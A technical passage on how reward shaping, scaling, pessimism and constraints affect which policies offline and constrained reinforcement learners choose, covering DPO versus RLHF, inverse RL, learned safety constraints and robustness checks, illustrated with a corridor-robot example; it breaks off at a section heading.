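A learner that chooses the action with the highest estimated value will often choose one it has overestimated. A learner that can act soon discovers the error by trying the action, but an offline learner can't. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes how an action that appears only a few times in the log can look best by luck, even when the log has plenty of data on a better action.

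The usual remedy is pessimism. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a simple version, which is to choose the action with the highest value of

$$\text{estimate} - \alpha \times \text{uncertainty}.$$

Pessimism lets the learner compete with any policy that the log covers well, whereas without it the log has to cover every policy the learner might consider. However, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, pessimism also makes the learner avoid poorly covered actions even when they are good.

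According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this kind of conservatism has been the dominant design principle of offline learning. A method can be conservative by imitating the logged actions, staying close to the logged policy, lowering value estimates or penalising uncertainty. A change in the reward affects these approaches differently.

### What must move with the reward

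Suppose the log contains only trips by the long route, worth 8.1, and the learner gives every action missing from the log a default value of 0. The robot then takes the long route. The short route would have been worth 9, so the robot gives up 0.9 but stays dry.

An engineer now adds a potential of 10 at the start and 0 everywhere else. The long route is then worth $8.1 - 10 = -1.9$. The learner has no data about the corridor, so the corridor keeps its default value of 0. Because 0 is higher than $-1.9$, the learner sends the robot into the corridor.

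The shaping theorem has not failed. The true shaped returns are $-1$ and $-1.9$, which differ by 0.9 as before. But the default is a fixed number and not a return, so shaping did not move it. If the engineer multiplies rewards by $k$ and then adds a potential, a default of $D$ has to become

$$D'(s) = kD - \Phi(s).$$

Here that gives $-10$, and the learner stays on the long route. A program can get the same result by treating each unseen action as a move to an end state with zero potential and applying the shaping term to that move too.

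Subtracting a constant from every reward causes the same problem. If the engineer subtracts 4, the long route is worth about $-2.7$, and the corridor, with its default value of 0, again looks better. A default of $-4/(1-\gamma) = -40$ is low enough for episodes of any length.

Scaling the rewards can change which policy a learner chooses if it subtracts an uncertainty penalty. Suppose the log contains both routes but few trips through the corridor, so the learner subtracts 2 from the short route's value and 0.5 from the long one's. The learner then prefers the long route, 7.6 to 7. If the engineer multiplies the rewards by ten and leaves the penalties unchanged, the learner prefers the short route, 88 to 80.5.

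| Form of pessimism | After potential shaping | After multiplying rewards by $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only logged actions allowed | No change needed | No change needed |
| Penalty for departing from the logged policy | No change needed | Multiply the penalty by $k$ |
| Uncertainty penalty calculated from counts | No change needed | Multiply the penalty by $k$ |
| Fixed default value for unseen actions | Subtract $\Phi(s)$ | Multiply the default by $k$ |

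When costs are shaped, any cost the learner assumes must be adjusted along with the budget. Suppose the learner knows both routes' rewards but has no cost data for the corridor, and assumes a cost of 1. An engineer shapes the cost with a starting potential of $-0.4$ and correctly raises the budget from 0.5 to 0.9. The dry route now costs 0.4. If the assumed cost of the corridor stays at 1 instead of rising to 1.4, the learner will accept any $p$ up to 0.83, although the designer's limit was 0.5.

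### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also make the reward almost irrelevant. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents for *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, most of them on 15 datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running and 15 of robot-arm tasks. They used five offline algorithms and replaced the true rewards in each dataset with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with their negatives.

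Many agents still behaved well. The table shows the average number of steps, out of a possible 1,000, that two simulated robots lasted before falling. ATAC and CQL are two of the algorithms, and the logs come from medium-quality policies.

| Robot and algorithm | Logged policy | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, CQL | 457 | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
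| Walker, ATAC | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, CQL | 840 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

Li and colleagues attribute the successes to what the log leaves out. An episode stops when the robot falls, and they also deleted the final transition of each fall from the logs with wrong rewards. Falling therefore takes the robot outside the logged data, which a pessimistic learner avoids. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a CMDP in which it maximises the logged reward while staying within the states and actions in the log. The reward then affects only the choice among policies that meet this constraint. If the corridor robot's log contains only the long route, $p = 0$ is the only such policy, so the robot learns it whatever the reward.

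The effect disappears when the log allows many ways of surviving. A simulated cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, and agents trained with wrong rewards did no better than the logged policy on most of its datasets. The true reward also mattered more when the logs mixed many policies. The comparison somewhat favours the wrong rewards, because Li and colleagues used the true score to choose separate settings for each reward in four of the algorithms, which someone with only the wrong reward could not have done.

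Li and colleagues also tested safety directly. On 16 datasets with labelled costs, they deleted every transition with a cost above zero and ran two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The results were broadly comparable to those of the best specialised algorithm for each task, but not on every task. On two tasks in which a simulated robot moves in a circle, ATAC, one of the two ordinary algorithms, had normalised costs of 2.79 and 4.45, against 0.69 and 1.05 for the specialised algorithms. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. The method still needs a safety signal, but uses it to select the data rather than to train the policy.

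Their theory treats potential shaping as harmless offline, because it keeps the ranking of policies. This is consistent with the corridor example, since they require enough pessimism, and a default of 0 stopped being pessimistic once shaping had pushed the logged return below it. ATAC and another of their algorithms avoid the problem by calculating the lowest value they will use from the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ in the data:

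$$V_{\min} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\min(-1, r_{\min}).$$

For the shaped corridor this is $-200$, far below the long route's $-1.9$.

Relabelling a log carries a related risk. Li and colleagues mention methods that replace missing rewards with the lowest possible reward. In their robot-arm experiments, they converted rewards from a 0–10 scale to a scale from $-1$ to 0. If an engineer had already filled the gaps with 0 and then converted only the real rewards, the unlabelled transitions would have had the highest possible reward. Li and colleagues also warn that relabelling cannot easily undo a bias towards certain behaviour in the log. By the same reasoning, a good score after a reward change does not show that the change was harmless if training with a reward of zero would have scored as well.

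### Direct preference optimisation

Developers often train language models on a fixed dataset of comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to these choices, then uses its scores to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, presented this as a way to train on preferences "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality".

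The derivation starts from the KL-regularised objective described earlier. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, with reward $r$, reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

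The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of such choices, says that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference matters, so $\beta\ln Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a formula for people's choices that contains the policy and no separate reward. DPO adjusts the policy until this formula fits the data, by minimising the average of

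$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer people chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

Because of the same cancellation, adding any function of the prompt, $f(x)$, to the reward changes neither the best policy nor the predicted choices. The addition multiplies $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. This amounts to potential shaping with a potential at the prompt alone, and it has the same drawback for fixed thresholds. A designer can use $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an implicit reward to compare two answers to one prompt, but blocking every answer that scores below 0 would be a mistake, because the preferences do not determine where zero lies for each prompt.

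For example, suppose a prompt has two answers, and the first has a reward 0.9 higher than the second. $\beta$ is 1, and the reference policy gives the first answer 10% of the time. People prefer the first answer in 71% of comparisons. With unlimited data, both RLHF and DPO end with a policy that gives the first answer 21% of the time, the same as for the cautious robot earlier.

### When the two methods agree

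*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and RLHF have the same set of optimal policies under three conditions. The reward models and the policies must be able to express the same reward functions, optimisation must be exact, and the policy network must be able to represent the policy that DPO would choose if it could choose any policy. The reference policy must also give every relevant answer a nonzero probability, since no finite reward can raise a probability of zero.

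Their theorem holds however few answers the data cover, but coverage is needed to narrow the set of optimal policies to one. Suppose a prompt has answers A, B and C, the reference policy gives them with probabilities 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data only compare A with B. If A's reward is 0.9 higher than B's and $\beta$ is 1, an optimal policy under DPO makes A about 2.46 times as likely as B. This can hold whether the policy gives C 6% or 90% of the time.

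RLHF has the same problem, because the comparisons do not determine C's reward either. If the reward model scores C the same as B, RLHF gives C 6% of the time. If it scores C about 4.9 higher than B, RLHF gives C 90% of the time. RLHF and DPO therefore share a set of optimal policies but may choose different ones. If C is unsafe, whether the model is acceptable depends on which policy is chosen. A pessimistic learner would lower C's value because nobody had tested it, but neither method does so by default. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO's loss contains the KL penalty only implicitly, through the reference probabilities. The loss therefore restrains only the answers in the data.

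If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the methods can agree and still misrepresent people's preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so both methods leave the reference policy unchanged. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that no Bradley–Terry reward can represent such cycles, which can arise when developers pool the choices of people who disagree.

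### Tests of the equivalence

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the two methods give equal results in practice. They trained models to summarise online posts. Offline DPO and the reward models started from the same network and used the same comparisons. For the online method, the current policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Both methods used DPO, so the choice of algorithm could not explain any difference in their results.

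With GPT-4o as judge, the online method's win rate stayed 10 to 12 percentage points higher as the amount of preference data varied. The reward model had no information beyond the original comparisons, so the theorem predicts no such gap. More training steps did not explain the gap, and nearly tripling the number of online prompts barely changed the result.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are good under simple rules. If so, the gap should shrink when judging is no easier than writing. They tested two such cases. Online training gained about 1 point at most when the task was to write two-word summaries, and nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

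Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a different explanation. They compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which adds one linear layer to the same language model, and trained both on the same data with the same loss. Both kinds of model learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. They ranked nearly every reworded pair the wrong way round, whereas models that simply failed to generalise would have been right about 50% of the time.

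This happens because training changes the two rewards differently. Updating an explicit model's linear layer affects the scores of other answers according to how similar their internal representations are to the trained answer's, and these representations tend to reflect meaning. The effect of updating an implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because the total probability is fixed.

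Razin and colleagues dispute the idea that implicit rewards do worse than explicit ones because they must learn to write good answers as well as judge them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models could not produce a single correct cycle, yet they judged unseen cases with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models.

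This weakens the explanation based on easier judging but does not refute it, since Swamy and colleagues' claim is about how much data a simple rule needs. The summarisation tests do not settle the matter either, because both explanations predict the smaller gaps. Two-word summaries leave little room for rewording, and ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so sensitivity to tokens should do less harm in both cases.

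The rewording result matters for a safety signal whichever explanation is right, because a model that has learned to reject the unsafe answers in its training data may still favour the same content in other words. A test that reuses the training wordings would not detect this.

### Constrained versions

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the best RLHF policy makes each preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. The example with 10% and 21% breaks this condition, because people prefer the first answer but the best policy usually gives the second. Yet both methods reach 21%, as their formulas imply. DPO stops there because the effect of the 71% of comparisons that favour the first answer then balances the effect of the 29% that favour the second. The "only if" in their theorem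 is therefore too strong, at least for exact optima. Their example does show that neither method guarantees that the preferred answer becomes the more likely one.

Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a term that favours a higher probability for the preferred answer. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. A stricter version requires the preferred answer to be more likely by a set margin in every pair. They call this version equivalent to RLHF with the same constraint, but they prove only that its margins are at least as large, which makes it a conservative approximation.

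A margin between two answers is also a weak safety constraint. A model could give a safe answer 2% of the time, the unsafe answer paired with it 1% of the time, and unsafe answers that appear in no pair the other 97% of the time.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) consider questions where reasonable people disagree, and constrain the total probability the policy assigns to answers from each perspective. They prove that the constraint changes how often each perspective appears but leaves the RLHF-optimal distribution of answers within each perspective unchanged.

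The same reasoning would apply to a limit on unsafe answers. If the unconstrained optimum gives unsafe answers 10% of the time and the limit is 1%, the constrained optimum multiplies the probability of every unsafe answer by 0.1 and of every safe one by 1.1. A penalty of about $2.4\beta$ on unsafe answers gives the same policy, but a prompt with a different share of unsafe answers needs a different penalty. However, the result concerns RLHF, and Dierking and colleagues train with fresh samples classified by a language model. A fixed set of comparisons does not measure how often the current policy gives unsafe answers.

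### The case for DPO

In DPO's defense, the theorem is correct and does not guarantee equal results from limited data. Swamy and colleagues themselves expect the gap to vanish as data become unlimited. With careful tuning, they also got much higher offline scores than previous work had reported, so some earlier comparisons may have been unfair to DPO.

An explicit reward model is not automatically a safe alternative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats optimising beyond what the preference data covers as the central risk for both methods. Razin and colleagues found that explicit models also lost accuracy on reworded or translated answers to general chat prompts, though less than implicit models did. When the prompts shifted from chat to mathematics and code, implicit models did as well as explicit ones or better.

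DPO is also much simpler to run, and the 2023 paper reported results similar to or better than existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, from 13.5% to 25.1%, while their own method reached 26.6%. A developer who mainly wants better answers to familiar kinds of prompt may reasonably accept the remaining gap. Someone who needs a limit on unsafe answers has to measure how often the trained model gives them, whichever method was used to train it.

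## Changed environments and changed starting conditions

Engineers often train a robot in one building or simulator and use it in another. The new floors may be wetter, the designer may choose a different discount factor, and trips may start from different doors. A transformation that preserved the acceptable policies in training may not preserve them in the new setting, because many of the earlier proofs rely on the transition probabilities, the discount factor or the starting states.

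### What each transformation depends on

Potential shaping survives any change in the transition probabilities, provided that the potential is zero wherever episodes now end.

It does not survive a change of discount factor. Suppose an engineer shapes the reward for a discount factor of 0.9 and later trains with 0.99, but leaves the shaping term alone. Each step then has a residue of

$$\big[0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] - \big[0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] = -0.09\,\Phi(s').$$

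With a discount factor of 0.99, the short route has a value of 9.9 and the long one about 9.8. A potential of 10 in the wet corridor and 0 in every other state was harmless at 0.9, but at 0.99 the residue lowers the short route's value to 9.0, so the long route looks better.

When the signal is a cost, the residue can loosen the budget constraint. Suppose the wet corridor has a potential of 5, so that entering it adds a cost of $1 + 4.5 = 5.5$ and leaving it subtracts 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the subtracted 5 is worth 4.95, so a wet trip has a total cost of only 0.55. A budget of 0.5 then allows $p \le 0.91$.

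A shaped budget also depends on where trips start. In the earlier two-door example, the front door had a potential of 1.2, the back door had 0, and the corrected budget was $-0.1$ because half the trips started at each. If 80% of trips start at the front, the budget should be $-0.46$. Leaving it at $-0.1$ lets the true expected cost reach 0.86. If only 20% start there, the old budget is too strict and limits the true expected cost to 0.14.

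A change that preserves only the optimal policies can fail when the best route closes or when a network cannot represent the best policy. If a flood closes the wet corridor, the robot takes the gravel path instead of the dry route, because the earlier change raised the gravel path's worth from 8.0 to 8.5, above the dry route's 8.1.

Fixed penalties have a similar weakness. A penalty of 1 per wet trip keeps the robot dry when the wet corridor is worth only 0.9 more than the dry route. If a locked door lengthens the dry route to five steps, that route is worth 6.56 and the corridor is worth 2.44 more. The robot then gets wet on every trip under the penalty, while a budget of 0 would still keep it dry.

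| Transformation | New transition probabilities | New discount factor | New starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping of a reward | Survives | Can fail | Survives |
| Potential shaping of a cost with a budget | Survives | Can fail | Survives if the engineer recalculates the budget |
| Positive scaling, with any budget scaled too | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Redistribution over next states | Can fail | Survives | Survives |
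| Masking unreachable transitions | Fails if the agent can now reach them | Survives | Fails if the agent can now reach them |
| Change that preserves only the optimal policies | Can fail | Can fail | Survives if it held in every state |
| Return decomposition with the same total on every sequence | Survives | Can fail if the learner discounts | Survives |
| Fixed penalty in place of a constraint | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

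### A flat cost for a risky choice

Redistributing cost over next states is the change most likely to cause trouble in a new building. Suppose the wet corridor's cost comes from falls, which cost 10 each and happen on 10% of entries. An engineer replaces this with a flat cost of 1 per entry. Every policy's expected cost stays the same, and the flat cost is easier to learn from because it doesn't vary from trip to trip.

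In a building with a more slippery floor, the robot falls on 30% of entries. The original cost per entry is now 3 on average, but the flat cost is still 1. With a budget of 0.5, the flat cost allows $p = 0.5$, which has a true expected cost of 1.5, three times the budget. The original cost would limit the robot to $p = 1/6$.

The two costs still rank policies in the same order, since both rise with $p$. Skalse and Abate describe a similar pair of rewards that agree on the ordering under every transition law, even though shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. In the corridor, the two costs no longer agree once the designer combines each with a reward. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each unit of cost. When falls happen on 30% of entries, the original cost gives an average penalty of 1.5 per wet trip, which is more than the 0.9 the corridor saves, so the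 robot avoids it. The flat cost gives a penalty of only 0.5, so the robot takes the corridor.

An engineer who wants a signal to work in several buildings should therefore make it penalize the harm itself, and keep the original signal even if training uses the flat version.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers a reward that would explain their behaviour. The program has to assume how the person chooses, usually that they act optimally, that they take better actions more often, or that they maximise return plus an entropy bonus. Under all three assumptions, redistributing reward over next states and potential shaping both leave the behaviour unchanged. The program therefore cannot tell from watching someone use the corridor whether they dislike falling or dislike entering.

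Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred in this way may favour the wrong policies under any other transition law. In their example, a person moves on a slippery grid, where a step right is equally likely to lead straight right, up and right, or down and right. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives $-1$ for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, so that both average 1. If their values for the other directions match, the two rewards explain the person's behaviour equally well. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

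Even a small change in the probabilities can have this effect, because the redistributed costs can be very large. A cost of 1,000 per fall and $-110$ per safe crossing averages 1 per entry when 10% of entries end in a fall. If the rate rises to 11%, the average rises to 12.1, while the average original cost rises only from 1 to 1.1.

The same problem arises when the program is wrong about the person's situation. Suppose the person has a discount factor of 0.9 and takes the short route on 71% of trips, as the robot with an entropy weight of 1 did earlier. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and looks only for a reward at the goal infers a reward of about 91 instead of 10, because arriving one step sooner matters much less at 0.99. If a robot then uses that reward with a discount factor of 0.9, it gains about 8.2 in discounted reward by taking the wet corridor, so a penalty of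 2 per wet trip no longer keeps it out. Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny mistake about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

These are worst cases, and a sensible program would seldom infer a reward of $-110$ for crossing safely. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple, and the program favors simple rewards, the inferred reward may be close to the true one with high probability. They add that redistribution becomes impossible if rewards depend only on the state and action. But this restriction helps only if the true reward has that form. A penalty for falling does not, so a program with this restriction would infer the flat penalty instead. A preference for simplicity wouldn't distinguish the two either, since "10 per fall" and "1 per entry" are about equally simple.

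Comparisons of whole trajectories can reveal more, because a person can compare a trip that ended in a fall with one that did not. Under the idealised error model described earlier, Skalse and colleagues found that such comparisons determine the reward up to masking and a restricted form of potential shaping. Shaping leaves the acceptable policies unchanged even when transition probabilities change, so a reward learned this way should transfer to the slippery building, provided that nothing possible there was impossible in training.

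### Low error and high regret

A learned reward can also fail in the building where the program learned it. Suppose the recorded trips use three routes worth 9, 8.1 and 5, and only 1% take the worst one. The program learns the first two values exactly but estimates the third as 10. Its average error over the recorded trips is only 0.05, because so few of them take the third route. But a robot trained on this reward takes that route every time, because it has the highest estimated value. The robot's regret, which is its loss compared with the best policy, is 4 per trip.

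Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances between rewards, called STARC metrics, that do limit regret. A program first removes the effects of potential shaping and redistribution from each reward, then scales both rewards to the same size, and finally measures how far apart they are. If the second reward ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, the loss under the first reward satisfies

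$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance implies that some pair of policies has high regret. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies in the same way.

To remove shaping and redistribution, the program can choose any policy $\pi$, calculate the value $V^\pi(s)$ of each state under it, and replace the reward by

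$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

This calculation uses the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so a small distance in the training environment does not limit regret in a new one. The metrics also ignore scale, so they are unsuitable on their own for a cost with a budget. In the slippery building, the flat cost and the original cost are at distance zero because they rank policies identically, yet the flat cost lets the robot use three times its budget.

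### Constraints that contain the demonstrator's abilities

A program can also infer a constraint from safe demonstrations by looking for places where the demonstrator could have earned more reward but chose not to go. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) argues that the inferred constraint is usually the set of states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid harm, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube. This set is larger than the set of harmful states, such as positions where a car has hit a tree.

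The first step of the proof shows that a driver who avoids every crash also avoids every state that makes a crash inevitable. The same policies are therefore optimal under either constraint, and demonstrations cannot be used to distinguish the two. In the second step, a program compares how often the demonstrator and an unconstrained learner visit each state. The learner visits every state, so if the demonstrator visits every state that is still safe, the states that only the learner visits are exactly those where a crash is inevitable.

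Suppose the demonstrator brakes at 4 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second, it needs 0.5 metres to stop, so the learned constraint forbids being within 0.5 metres of a wall at that speed. A robot that brakes at only 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop from the same speed.

Qadri and colleagues conclude that a constraint learned from a highly agile demonstrator works for a less agile robot. This is right if the robot plans ahead, because it will start braking 2 metres away to stay out of the forbidden region. But if an engineer uses the constraint as a last-moment check, which brakes only at the edge of that region, the robot will hit the wall.

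A constraint learned from a less agile demonstrator is too cautious for a more agile robot. If the demonstrator needed 2 metres of clearance, the robot will keep 2 metres away even where 0.5 metres would be enough, and it may find no permitted way through a narrow passage.

Qadri and colleagues also say that a constraint learned from a moderately agile demonstrator makes a clumsy robot too cautious, but this does not follow from their assumptions. If the demonstrator could not avoid a crash from some state, the clumsier robot could not either, so a robot that plans ahead gives up no safe state by obeying the constraint.

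Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change its speed and turn at rates of up to 1.5, and the other at rates of up to 0.7. For each version, the constraint learned from about 200 tasks resembled the backward reachable tube that a standard solver computed. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to limited coverage in the demonstrations, since the method can label a safe place dangerous if no demonstrator visited it.

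To recover the harmful states themselves, they suggest that future work learn constraints from demonstrators with different abilities and keep only the states that every constraint forbids. In the earlier *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) instead use the known dynamics to generate trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrator's. Such a trajectory must break the constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. They report that the method generalises across dynamics and learns a guaranteed subset of the constraint. A subset avoids false alarms, but a robot that avoids only the states in it can still enter a harmful state that the method missed.

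### Constraints learned from comparisons

People can also teach a constraint by saying which of two trajectories is safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that a learned cost function can rank every trajectory correctly and still get the expected cost wrong. Suppose nine trajectories in ten have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 10, for an average of 1. If the learned cost of the tenth is 2, the ranking is the same but the average is 0.2, so a policy that exceeds a budget of 0.5 would appear to meet it.

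Such underestimates are likely because accidents often lead to further accidents, so a few trajectories have very high costs. Li and colleagues argue that the standard Bradley–Terry model tends to infer a more symmetric spread. They add a "dead zone", which requires the program to assign unsafe trajectories a cost well above the threshold instead of just above it. In three simulated navigation tasks, they compared the true costs of the trained policies:

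| Task | Budget | Trained on the true cost | Standard comparison model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The standard model exceeded the budget by 20% to 35%. The new method stayed within it on average but had lower returns, with 23.41 against 24.26 on the first task and 3.20 against 4.09 on the second.

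Part of this improvement came from fresh labels. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons collected in advance, the true costs on the first two tasks were 22.70 and 37.48, both over budget. As the policy changed, it produced trajectories unlike those in the original data. In the full method, people therefore label some new trajectories, and the algorithm adjusts the dead zone until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labels. A robot moved to a new building would probably need new labels for the same reason. The proof shows only that the dead zone raises the costs of unsafe trajectories. Setting the dead zone too high made the policy too cautious. Li and colleagues also assumed in their experiments that people never make mistakes when comparing trajectories.

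### Budgets that hold in several environments

In a robust constrained MDP, the designer specifies which environments the robot might face and requires the budget to hold in all of them, rather than relying on a signal to transfer. If the fall rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the robot has to meet its budget at 30%, which limits it to $p = 1/6$ and a return of 8.25. This works only with the original cost. The flat cost doesn't depend on the fall rate, so a robust planner that used it would still choose $p = 0.5$.

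The guarantee can be expensive. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) studies a factory owner who decides when to repair a machine, aiming to keep running costs low and losses from poor or missed production within a limit. A number $\sigma$ sets how far most of the transition probabilities may depart from their observed values. The lowest running cost that could be guaranteed rose from 85 at $\sigma = 0$ to 123 at 0.05 and about 160 at 0.1. At 0.3, no policy met the limit for all the permitted probabilities.

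A more precise description of the uncertainty can make the guarantee less conservative. When Varagapriya also capped the combined size of the deviations in each state at 0.1, a feasible policy existed even at $\sigma = 0.3$, with a guaranteed running cost of about 137. But such problems are hard to solve. With 25 states, the gap between the best policy found in two hours and the proven lower bound ranged from 5% to 88%. The guarantee also holds only within the stated set. If the robot falls on 40% of entries, $p = 1/6$ has an expected cost of 0.67, above the budget of 0.5.

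A robot that can measure its new environment can be less cautious. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) train on many simulated tasks and learn a good policy for each, plus one policy that is safe in all of them. In the corridor, the safe policy would be to stay dry, which incurs no cost whatever the fall rate. In a new task, the robot starts with the safe policy, then uses one of the other policies in a small share of episodes. If the rewards or costs differ too much from the predictions, it drops that policy and tries another. Otherwise, it gradually uses the policy more often.

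With high probability, every policy the robot uses along the way provably meets the budget on average. The number of trials needed depends on how varied the tasks are and grows with $1/(\xi^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $\xi$ is the margin by which the safe policy meets the budget in every task and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of return. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in general.

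The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, and that almost every possible task is very close to a training task. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.5, the distance must be at most about 0.0003. Distance here is the largest difference in rewards, costs, starting probabilities or transition probabilities. Raising the fall rate from 10% to 30% is a distance of 0.2.

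## How to test whether a transformation changed the acceptable policies

An engineer can test a changed signal directly instead of relying on a theorem whose conditions may not hold. The six checks below are roughly in order of increasing effort, and only the last requires training. Each starts from the written description of the acceptable policies, including the environments and starting states in which it has to hold.

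### 1. Solve both problems in a small model

Start with a model small enough to solve exactly, such as the corridor. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. Some policy produces these frequencies exactly when they are non-negative and satisfy, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a),$$

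where $\mu_0$ gives the starting probabilities. Because return and cost are linear in these frequencies, as in the duality proof, a linear program can find the highest return within a budget.

Comparing the two optimal values is not enough, because they can match even when the acceptable policies differ. In the corridor, the constrained problem and the Lagrangian with a multiplier of 0.9 both have an optimal value of 8.55. A second linear program should therefore find the highest original cost among all policies that reach 8.55 in the transformed problem. That cost is 1, twice the budget, so some policies that are optimal for the Lagrangian violate the original constraint.

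The same method works for any set of policies defined by linear conditions. Suppose the designer accepts a cost of at most 0.5 and a return of at least 8.5. One program finds the highest original cost among the policies that pass the transformed conditions, and another finds the lowest original return. Further programs test the transformed conditions on the originally acceptable policies, to find any that the transformation has excluded. If every condition holds in both directions, the sets are the same. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses a similar worst case to measure the distance between two rewards, taking the largest loss under one reward among all the optimal policies of the other.

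To test the whole policy ordering, the engineer can look for a number $k > 0$ and a potential $\Phi$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R'(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[k\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)]$$

for every state and action. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, a solution exists exactly when the ordering is unchanged, provided the agent can reach every state. For the earlier bonus of 1 on the last step of the long route, there is a solution with $k = 0.1$. The ordering survives, but the gap between the routes has shrunk from 0.9 to 0.09, so an entropy bonus of the same weight now has ten times as much influence.

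These results hold only for the model, so the engineer should repeat the test with other plausible fall rates, discount factors and starting states. If the limit applies to each episode's total cost, the engineer has to add the cost so far to the state. If the designer has banned randomised policies, the engineer has to compare the deterministic ones individually, because the linear program includes randomised policies too.

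### 2. Compare returns along sampled trajectories

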